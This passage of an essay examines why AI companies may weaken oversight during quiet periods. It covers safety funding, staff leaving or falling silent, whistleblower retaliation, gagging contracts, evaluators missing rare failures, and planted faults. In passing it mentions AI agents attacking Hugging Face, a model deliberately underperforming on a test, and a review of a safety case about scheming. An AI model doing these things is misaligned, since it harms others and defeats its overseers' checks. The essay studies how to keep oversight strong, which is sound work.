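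Voters may not be as short-sighted as these results suggest. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and communal relief such as clearing debris won no votes either. They also may not have known about the preparedness spending. In two large national surveys reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even at the expense of relief or other programmes. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who spent on prevention over those who spent on relief. Ballot measures to fund prevention passed about as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

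If they are right, prevention gets less money because few people hear about it and because officials misjudge what the public wants. Similarly, a company's board might be willing to pay for evaluators through a long calm period, but a manager who assumes otherwise could cut the request before the board sees it.

Pandemic preparedness has had the same problem. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress greatly increased funding for state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. The main grant then shrank from more than $900 million a year in the early 2000s to less than $700 million by 2019, before allowing for inflation. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 brought emergency money that soon ran out. Public opinion is unlikely to be the cause here either, since the surveys by Gilens and colleagues found strong support for prevention, for disease as well as weather, before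 Covid-19, at its height and after people had begun to pay less attention to it.

Private donors can behave differently from governments. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It did this while memories of Covid-19 were fading.

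### Money for AI safety in 2025 and 2026

AI safety funding grew quickly at the field's largest philanthropic funder between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, though it should have shrunk if calm makes funders lose interest. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its giving to all causes rose by a little over half in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so AI safety's share also grew.

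Other funders grew too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking or giving grants, lists 13 of them. These are the nine that expected to give the most in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
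| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here because Manifund added up two of Coefficient's funds, which cover more than the $351 million does. The 13 funders together come to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. By November the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June, and Longview had removed its $200 million target from its website. Without those two funders, the total still rises more than two and a half times.

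Some funders did cut back. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over the kinds of grants it made, and a successor fund has opened. The AI Safety Fund, started in 2023 with more than $10 million by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, announced no new recipients in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Its decline fits the claim that safety budgets shrink when nothing goes wrong better than anything the philanthropists did, but the sum is tiny for the companies behind it.

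Governments also put money into AI safety before anything had gone badly wrong. In 2023 Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute, which built on a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American institute in 2024. The British institute now runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Manifund. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

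The American institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, which lost staff in 2025 when the Trump administration cut the civil service. It isn't publicly clear how many of the departing staff had tested AI models. The administration was also shrinking agencies that had nothing to do with AI, so a calm period probably didn't cause the cuts, but they may still have reduced the government's ability to warn of AI failures.

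The best test of the claim would be how many people the leading AI companies employ on safety, what those people cost and how much computing power they get, but the companies don't regularly publish these figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but that doesn't show how much the team received. The totals above wouldn't reveal whether a company had cut its own safety staff while philanthropy boomed, because grants go mostly to people outside these companies.

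### Why the money grew anyway

In the early years of AI, outside funders seem to have done the opposite of what the claim predicts, since their spending rose before the failures of July 2026 as well as after. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The break-in may have sped up some of those grants, but by September Coefficient Giving had been accelerating its grantmaking for about a year and a half. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how one research group is expanding with funding commitments it received in 2025.

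Many of these funders began paying for AI safety because of arguments about what future models might do, and probably never relied on past incidents. Each more capable model made those arguments seem more urgent, whether or not the previous one had caused harm. A manager who judges the danger by what has already happened could become more relaxed over the same years.

The early spending proved useful when a serious failure came, because a company can hire investigators after an incident only if somebody has already paid for them to learn the work. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Redwood Research, is a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

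Spending on more capable AI also grew, from a much larger base. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together put roughly $250 billion into data centres and other capital investment in 2024 and roughly $400 billion in 2025. Coefficient's AI safety grants grew faster than that, but in 2025 all the funders on Manifund's list together granted about $1.40 for every $1,000 the four companies invested. The comparison is crude because the companies use much of this equipment for other things, and the grant total excludes what AI developers spend on their own safety staff. Still, safety funding can double and fall further behind the testing needed if there are many more models and each can do more.

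Much of the money for safety work also comes from the AI boom. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds, but Stan notes that this depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic had done so by late November, when Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's biggest donors, have much of their wealth in AI.

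So far, the quiet years have also been boom years, so rising wealth could have hidden any loss of interest among donors. If AI progress stalled, alarming incidents and safety funding might both decline, and it would be hard to tell whether donors had stopped worrying or become poorer. One person who commented on Chen's questions thought the loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in such a world. That would be true only while the stall lasted, because if progress picked up again, the field would need researchers who might by then have found other jobs.

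## Why dissenting staff leave or stop speaking

Even without budget cuts, a company can lose cautious staff because some resign from well-paid jobs when nobody acts on what they find, and others stay but stop raising concerns. The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice they face in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes them put off leaving and try voice first.

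Exit is usually easier than voice, which takes time and effort and may achieve nothing. Hirschman therefore worried that easy exit would weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a bad public school move their children to private schools, the officials who run it lose their most persistent critics, and may even welcome their departure. Because the school is funded by taxes, it lacks the financial reason to improve that a shop has when it loses customers.

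An AI company that loses safety researchers is in much the same position as the school. Customers rarely know which evaluator has resigned, and the next release may come out sooner. But researchers who could easily find another job have less to fear from complaining, and a manager who wants to keep them has to listen. Psychologists who later tested Hirschman's scheme found that good alternatives encouraged both exit and voice. A strong job market could therefore make safety staff both more outspoken and more likely to leave.

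### Why a lull discourages speaking up

Ignoring a warning seems more reasonable after some quiet years. In the earlier example, each warning from Evaluator A had an 8% chance of being correct when 1% of years were dangerous. A manager who now believes that only 0.1% of years are dangerous would put that chance at less than 1%. The delay A asks for is just as disruptive as before, so the manager sees much less reason to agree to it. A calm decade justifies only a small part of the drop from 1% to 0.1%, but A can't quickly prove this.

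The job also becomes less rewarding for A, who will probably go the whole decade without giving one correct warning. A can point mostly to delays, while colleagues who build products have releases to show for their work.

Staff who stay may then stop raising concerns. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, used that term for the widespread withholding of information about problems and traced it to two causes. Managers dislike negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and tend to dismiss it or attack whoever gave it. Many managers also believe, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that the people at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Managers who think this way centralise decisions and seldom ask for criticism, so employees conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

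Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version for general readers, explains how employees can exaggerate the danger of speaking up. If someone objects to a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the objection was the reason, and the story spreads. Managers mistake the silence for agreement. During a lull, a manager who hears few warnings might conclude that few people are worried. Employees who are worried might notice the manager's indifference and decide that speaking up is pointless.

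Morrison and Milliken found that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. Their 2003 study with Patricia Hewlin, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, also found 85%, in interviews with 40 full-time employees. Both figures would include someone who kept quiet only once in their career, so they are weak evidence of how often staff withhold serious warnings.

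Neither theory is specifically about calm periods. Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be worst in highly competitive businesses whose resources were shrinking, and in organisations with many layers of management. The leading AI companies are highly competitive, but they have had plenty of money, so the theory doesn't clearly predict how silent their staff will be.

### A model of selective exit

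Departures can lead to more departures. Suppose a company has 20 safety staff whose concern about the danger is scored from 1 to 20, with one person at each score. Anyone whose score is more than 5 points above the group's average leaves, and the company doesn't replace them.

| Round | Staff at the start | Average concern | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.5 | 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 |
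| 2 | 15 | 8 | 14 and 15 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 12 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | nobody |

Nine people have left by the end, although only five were unhappy at the start. The person who scores 12 started only 1.5 points above the average and had no reason to leave. After three rounds of departures, that person is 5.5 points above it. If only people who score at least 12 would object when a manager shortens an evaluation, the team has gone from nine possible objectors to none without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

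People who write about AI safety often call the departure of dissenting staff "evaporative cooling", because a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

How many people leave depends heavily on how much disagreement they can tolerate. In a group with scores from 1 to n, the average is (n + 1)/2, so the most worried person is (n − 1)/2 points above it. If people tolerate a gap of t points, where t is a whole number, departures stop once n has fallen to 2t + 1. From a starting group of 20, 11 people leave if the tolerance is 4 points, seven if it is 6, and three if it is 8. Each extra point keeps two people, one who would have left at once and one who would have followed later. A manager who makes dissenters slightly more comfortable may therefore keep some people who had not yet thought of leaving.

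Hiring can slow the process or hide it. Suppose the company fills every vacancy before anyone else reconsiders, and go back to a tolerance of 5 points:

- If the new people are as worried as the average of those who stayed, nine of the original staff still leave. The team has 20 members throughout, but its average concern falls from 10.5 to 6.7.
- If they match the original average of 10.5, seven of the original staff leave and the average settles at 8.2.
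- If they all score 14, six leave and the average settles at about 9.5.
- If they are exactly as worried as the people they replace, they soon leave too. The same five posts keep changing hands, but the other 15 people stay.

The first case is probably the easiest to fall into, since interviewers tend to like candidates who share their views. To outsiders, the safety team would look fully staffed, with ordinary turnover.

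Staff who stay but stop speaking can set off the same process as staff who leave. Suppose the five most worried people say nothing, and their colleagues judge the group's opinion by what they hear. The average concern among those still speaking falls to 8, so the people at 14 and 15 feel isolated and go quiet too. Eventually nine people are silent, the same number who would have left. The company is better off than if they had left, because they can still see the test results and might speak up in an emergency, but a manager listening to the team's discussions would hear the same opinions in either case.

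In the model, people decide whether to leave by comparing their concern with their colleagues'. If they instead left whenever their own concern was above 15.5, only the first five would go. Resignations may also alarm those who remain. If everyone who stays becomes more worried by the same amount, the gaps between them don't change and the same people leave. But if resignations mostly alarm the people who were least worried, the gaps narrow and the departures stop sooner. Concern is also different from skill, so a team could lose its nine most worried members and still have its best evaluators.

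### What happens to people who report problems

Fear of punishment is one reason staff stay silent. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares two surveys of federal employees on this subject, one from 1992 with 13,432 respondents and one from 2010 with about 42,000. In 2010, 11% of respondents said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the previous year, and 35% of those had not reported it.

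Among employees who reported something and whose identity became known, 36% said managers had punished them or threatened to, almost the same share as in 1992. On a separate question, 44% said nothing had happened to them, and 7% said management had given them credit. The punishments were often hard to prove, such as poor appraisals or shunning by colleagues.

The survey has no comparison group of similar employees who kept quiet, so it can't show how many of the poor appraisals would have happened anyway. It also went only to current employees, so it leaves out most people who lost their jobs. On the other hand, it records what people believed happened, and some may have mistaken an ordinary decision for revenge.

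Employees said they cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, an earlier survey, from 1983, found that 69% of those who knew of misconduct had not reported it, and the most common reason, given by 53%, was that nothing would be done. If AI evaluators are similar, protecting them from punishment would help less than showing them that somebody follows up their warnings. That is harder to show during a calm period, because fewer warnings visibly prevent something.

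The outcomes reported in lawsuits are worse. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied people who sued companies for defrauding the US government between 1994 and 2012. Of these, 897 were employees who had first complained inside the company. They said that the company ignored the complaint in 60% of cases, tried to cover up the problem in 10% and opened an investigation in 6%. The company fired them in 37% of cases and refrained from any retaliation in only 20%.

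These figures come from the employees' own court documents, again without a comparison group. They also exclude complaints that companies resolved without a lawsuit, so they probably exaggerate how badly a typical complaint turns out. An earlier study of 17 employee whistleblowers by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which Dey and colleagues cite, found that 82% were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

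The whistleblowers' later careers were less bleak. Dey and colleagues found 89 of them on a professional networking site. On average, they had taken 1.1 years to find a new job. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost. This part of the study has no comparison group either, and people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile.

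To compare incomes, the researchers matched 86 whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company and followed both groups for up to ten years. The whistleblowers ended up in neighbourhoods with median incomes 7–9% lower, which the researchers treat as a loss of up to $6,500 a year. They found no difference in divorces or criminal records. Neighbourhood income is a rough guide to what one person earns, and the matched colleagues may not have known about the fraud and so may never have faced the same choice.

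The researchers compare this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, because the law gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. That figure is an average over all the lawsuits, only 18.5% of which ended in a settlement. An AI evaluator who warns that a lawful release is too risky would have no recovered money to share, but could still face the same retaliation. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI alleges such retaliation in a lawsuit reported in Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

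Whistleblowing seems to change how companies behave. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies facing whistleblower allegations with control companies. For at least two years after the allegation, the accused companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than the controls. The sample was 317 large public companies, according to Newswise, which carries university press releases. An employee at each had complained to a federal agency of retaliation between 2003 and 2010.

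Unlike a resignation letter, a federal complaint can lead a regulator to examine a company's accounts. Managers knew this, and that alone could have made them more careful. Regulators can also check accounts against fairly clear rules, whereas an AI company and its evaluator may disagree about a danger that has never occurred. None of these studies follows people who resigned quietly, so they offer no evidence that doing so changes anything.

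### Contracts that silence people who have left

People who leave a company can often speak more freely than before, although Hirschman treated leaving ("exit") and speaking up ("voice") as alternatives. They lose that freedom if they sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements until 2024. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company's exit papers banned departing staff from criticising it for life, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. According to a passage from her report that Futurism quoted, employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. This stake in the company, which they had already earned, was probably worth millions of dollars.

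The secrecy made the agreement more effective. Outsiders can discount former employees' silence if they know those employees are barred from criticising the company, but otherwise they may take it as a sign that there was nothing bad to report. The remaining staff could also mistake a resignation over safety for an ordinary change of job, and so learn nothing from it about the danger.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Leaked documents then suggested that he had known, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The threat could still have done harm, because the people it worked best on would have stayed silent and given the company no reason to carry it out.

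On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company released most of them from these agreements. OpenAI also said that it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Ordinary confidentiality agreements can still apply, so a former evaluator who is free to call a company reckless may be unable to reveal the test result that would prove it.

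In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind objected to similar contract clauses, which restrict criticism for life. Google replied that it doesn't hold people to the restriction once they have left, and that new recruits now get different contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The researchers want it to change the old contracts too. They have good reason, because a company that doesn't enforce a clause today could start enforcing it after an embarrassing disclosure.

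Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Meta, published a critical memoir in 2025. Meta successfully argued that the book broke a non-disparagement contract, and she may not promote it. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, quotes her describing the effect: "So many times I go to say something and just... stop." Meta disputes both the book and her legal case. Her allegations mostly concern the company's treatment of users, but an AI researcher with the same contract would have the same reasons for caution.

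In November 2026 the Meta whistleblower Wynn-Williams called for AI insiders to be free to speak. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just proposed letting victims of crime or workplace harassment talk to anyone, even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026). An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous is usually not a victim of either, so the proposal as described would not help.

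### Whether worried researchers should stay

Researchers who think their employer is reckless disagree about what to do. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a case for working inside such a company. He imagines an AI company that is in a hurry and mostly unconcerned about the danger, but has about ten employees who take it seriously. They have only a little computing power and can't demand anything that would slow their colleagues down much. He thinks they could still reduce the risk considerably by choosing measures that fit these limits. For example, they might monitor what the company's models do when they work unsupervised, and collect evidence of misbehaviour that could persuade other people.

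Another argument for staying is that the next candidate probably cares less about safety, having accepted an offer that a more worried person refused. The person who refused then has to find work elsewhere, perhaps using a grant that another safety researcher would have received. This argument was stronger when grants were scarce. Now that outside funders have much more money, someone who leaves is more likely to keep working on safety without displacing anyone.

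People who stay may also influence their colleagues. An engineer who has lunch every day with someone who worries about the models may take the danger more seriously than one who only reads about it. But a researcher surrounded by confident engineers may gradually stop worrying. Supporters of staying admit this but expect the worried person to do more good than harm, though they have no measurements to support it.

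Critics think Shlegeris overestimates what ten people could achieve. If the ten can use only measures that inconvenience nobody, they can't stop a release, and stopping one may be the only thing that would help. Their presence could even do harm, because a company can point to its safety team when regulators propose stricter rules, or when it recruits idealistic engineers who would otherwise work elsewhere. Some critics would rather such a company had no safety team, so that everyone could see how little it cared about safety.

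Defenders reply that insiders at least know what is happening. They can leave a written record of their warnings, blow the whistle if the company does something flagrantly dangerous, and be ready if its leaders change their minds. One critic responded by asking when insiders would act if they had not already done so. Someone waiting for a more serious violation may never find one serious enough, particularly if each step is only slightly worse than the last.

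Others regard resignation as the stronger signal. Salib (2024) argued this in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, after the heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned and the company dissolved the team. OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI safety, with the most capable models and enormous resources. Salib argued that people who sincerely believed in the danger would leave only if it had become clear that the company no longer supported their work. If the team had simply become unnecessary, he thought, its leaders could have moved to equally well-paid work on making models more capable.

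Outsiders can learn more from a resignation when the person gave up more to leave. Someone who moves to a rival's safety team for similar pay has given up much less than Salib assumes, and may only have preferred the other company. Resignations also attract less attention if they become routine. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. One more resignation after those would probably have been less noticed. And a researcher can resign from a company only once, so any later evidence has to come from someone else.

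The selective exit model partly supports the case for staying. If the five most worried people stay and keep speaking, the other four have no reason to leave. If they stay but say nothing, the company keeps people who could recognise a dangerous result, but their colleagues become as isolated as if they had left. Resigning quietly is worse, because the company loses their skill and nobody learns why they left.

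A researcher who decides to stay could write down what would justify leaving, such as a manager overruling a failed safety test or cutting off access to test results, and give a copy to a friend outside the company. The note need not contain anything confidential. After several years among less worried colleagues, the researcher could return to that standard, and the friend could ask why the researcher was still there if the conditions had been met.

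## How evaluators come to miss rare failures, and how planted faults keep them in practice

An AI company can become worse at catching rare failures even if every evaluator stays and speaks freely, because people searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

### Why searchers miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner simulated airport baggage screening by having volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, according to ASIS International's *Spotting IEDs Amid the iPods* (2007), and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

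The usual explanation is that searchers need more evidence before they say yes when targets are rare. If half the images contain tools, a vague shape that might be a hammer is worth reporting, but if hardly any do, the shape is probably something else, so the searcher lets it pass. Searchers may also give up sooner on each image when they expect to find nothing.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, separates this threshold from the searcher's ability to tell targets from other things. Suppose we can score the impression each image makes on the searcher, and that scores average 0 for images without a tool and 3 for images with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If a share p of the images contain a tool, a searcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should say yes whenever the score is above 1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3. This threshold rises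 as tools become rarer.

| Images with a target | Targets the volunteers missed | Targets missed at the threshold with fewest mistakes | False alarms at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% | 0.1% |

The volunteers missed fewer rare targets than this ideal searcher would. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a tool, the ideal searcher finds 49 of them and raises 12 false alarms. A searcher who kept the threshold at 1.5 would find 93 but raise about 660 false alarms. Keeping the threshold there is better if missing a tool does at least 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. A company that scores its evaluators by how often they are right therefore encourages them to miss rare failures, and would prefer Evaluator B to Evaluator A.

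Later experiments support the threshold explanation. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The effect was not reliably smaller for radiologists and airport screeners than for novices. The true effect may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

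Most of these experiments had targets in 2–5% of trials, but serious AI failures are likely to be much rarer. In a video game about airport screening, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

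Some psychologists think the threshold only partly explains why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get into the habit of answering "no" too quickly, and that they catch many of their mistakes if they can change their answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and blamed lapses of attention. If these explanations are right, evaluators might benefit from shorter shifts and a chance to review their decisions.

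But most simple remedies have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped: short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they were right. Even that raised the number of false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other failures, such as filming the searchers or showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. One team eliminated the effect by asking people which object looked most like the target, but with that question people pick something in every image. The effect returned when other researchers also asked whether that object was a target.

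### Skills that people stop using

A raised threshold leaves the skill intact, but skills also fade without practice. Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled the research on this fading in 1998. After more than a year without practice, people's performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, enough to put a typical person in the bottom 8% of people who had just finished training. Performance fell more on mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical ones. Evaluators who test models every week get plenty of practice at testing, but they may have none at investigating a real emergency or stopping a release.

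People can also lose practice when a machine takes over part of their work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics had the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The two groups were different patients seen in different months, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

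### How far this applies to AI evaluators

None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, and only part of an evaluator's job resembles them. The closest match is reading transcripts of what a model wrote and did, or checking outputs that an automated monitor has flagged. The evaluator sees many items, nearly all harmless, and has to decide quickly whether each one matters. The effect doesn't seem to depend on viewing separate images. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who continuously watched a changing display, which is more like following an AI agent as it works.

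Frequent minor misbehaviour may not keep evaluators alert to serious failures. When people search for several kinds of target at once, they are more likely to miss the rarer kinds. An evaluator who sees models flatter their users every day might still overlook the first model that deliberately does badly on a test.

Other parts of an evaluator's job differ from baggage screening. Wolfe's volunteers knew what a tool looked like, but evaluators may not know what the next serious failure will look like. Unlike baggage screeners, evaluators can also provoke the failure they are looking for. A red team that spends all day trying to make a model break its rules sees many more violations than someone who reads ordinary conversations, so rarity should affect it less. And an evaluator who spends two weeks investigating one model can follow up a vague suspicion instead of deciding within seconds.

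Feedback may matter too. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Evaluators seldom find out, because nobody rechecks most of the transcripts they pass as harmless. In some tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen their definition of a rare thing until they find it again. An evaluator might likewise start reporting trivial faults during a lull, which would annoy colleagues but wouldn't make the evaluator miss more. The laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate the effect on evaluators.

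Evaluators also miss more if they have less time. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told her that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. A test that took a month by hand may well take a day by machine, so the shorter schedule doesn't prove that the testing got worse. But running tests faster doesn't help evaluators find a danger if they need two months to think of testing for it.

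### Handing evaluation to AI

AI models don't get bored, so using them as evaluators might avoid the low-prevalence effect, but how well this works depends on the task. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in November. Two scored about the same as guessing, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored lower.

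With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20. Even the best model's result is hard to distinguish from luck, and the rerun doesn't show that newer models are worse. The estimate for humans is well outside that range. TASTE tests how well models judge research, though, and a model that is bad at this might be very good at finding a suspicious command in a long transcript. The results are a reason to keep people in charge of deciding which dangers to look for, even if AI does most of the reading.

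AI reviewers also have thresholds, which depend on their instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise weak research proposals. With standard instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, caught only 5% of the weak proposals and accepted all the sound ones. With more aggressive instructions, it caught 56% of the weak ones but rejected 26% of the sound ones. A manager tired of false alarms could raise an AI reviewer's threshold by changing a few words in its instructions, although the threshold won't rise by itself during a calm period.

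Evaluators who hand over their work may also stop understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how this could happen at Google. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the skills to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers looked for ways in which severe harm could happen anyway, and one of them required no bad intentions on the model's part:

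1. Teams use AI for low-risk jobs such as reviewing code and writing documentation.
2. The AI does good work, so people give it more freedom and check it less.
3. It takes over the work of senior engineers, at first with supervision and then with less and less.
4. It writes most of the new software or runs much of the research, and the staff no longer understand the result well enough to notice when something has gone wrong.

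This is organisational drift in which the AI's own clean record is the calm period. By the rule of three, 100 code reviews without a serious mistake are still compatible with a serious mistake in 3% of reviews, which could be far too many for software that guards other models. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider this pathway "highly plausible" unless a company has robust oversight. They base this judgement on experience in other industries, because they had little contact with Google DeepMind and did not observe its teams at work.

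Their own review also shows how slow careful human evaluation can be. Six people each spent about one day a week on it, and a single round of comments took three months. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for only four months, so a review at that pace would have lasted for most of the time its findings mattered.

### Planted threats at airports

Because the failures evaluators look for are rare, a company can plant some. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea back to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned suggestions that radar operators and factory inspectors might do better if someone inserted artificial signals among the real ones.

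Airports now do this routinely with threat image projection. While a screener looks at an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the system sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. A screener who notices a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. If it wasn't, a colleague searches the bag. The system typically adds threats to 1–4% of bags and records how many each screener finds. In the European Union, screeners who find too few have to take extra training.

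Planted targets seem to help people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had 32 students search for two kinds of rare letter on a screen. The students found 68% of the real targets without planted letters and 76% with them. False alarms did not rise significantly. The researchers also cite a study in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. Independent researchers can't easily check how well the method works in the United States, because the performance data are classified.

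Other precautions may work just as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases to the scans did not improve detection beyond what two readers per scan could achieve. But a second reader roughly doubles the work of reading, while planting faults in 2% of an evaluator's transcripts adds about 2%, plus the work of creating the faults.

Planted threats also measure how good each screener is, which would otherwise be impossible during a long calm period. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Early in that period, a screener's score became a fairly consistent guide to ability after about 100 planted threats. Decisions with serious consequences for the screener would need several hundred.

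The researchers checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. For a screener with the average 79% chance of finding the item, that increase would bring the chance to about 85%.

### Models with planted faults

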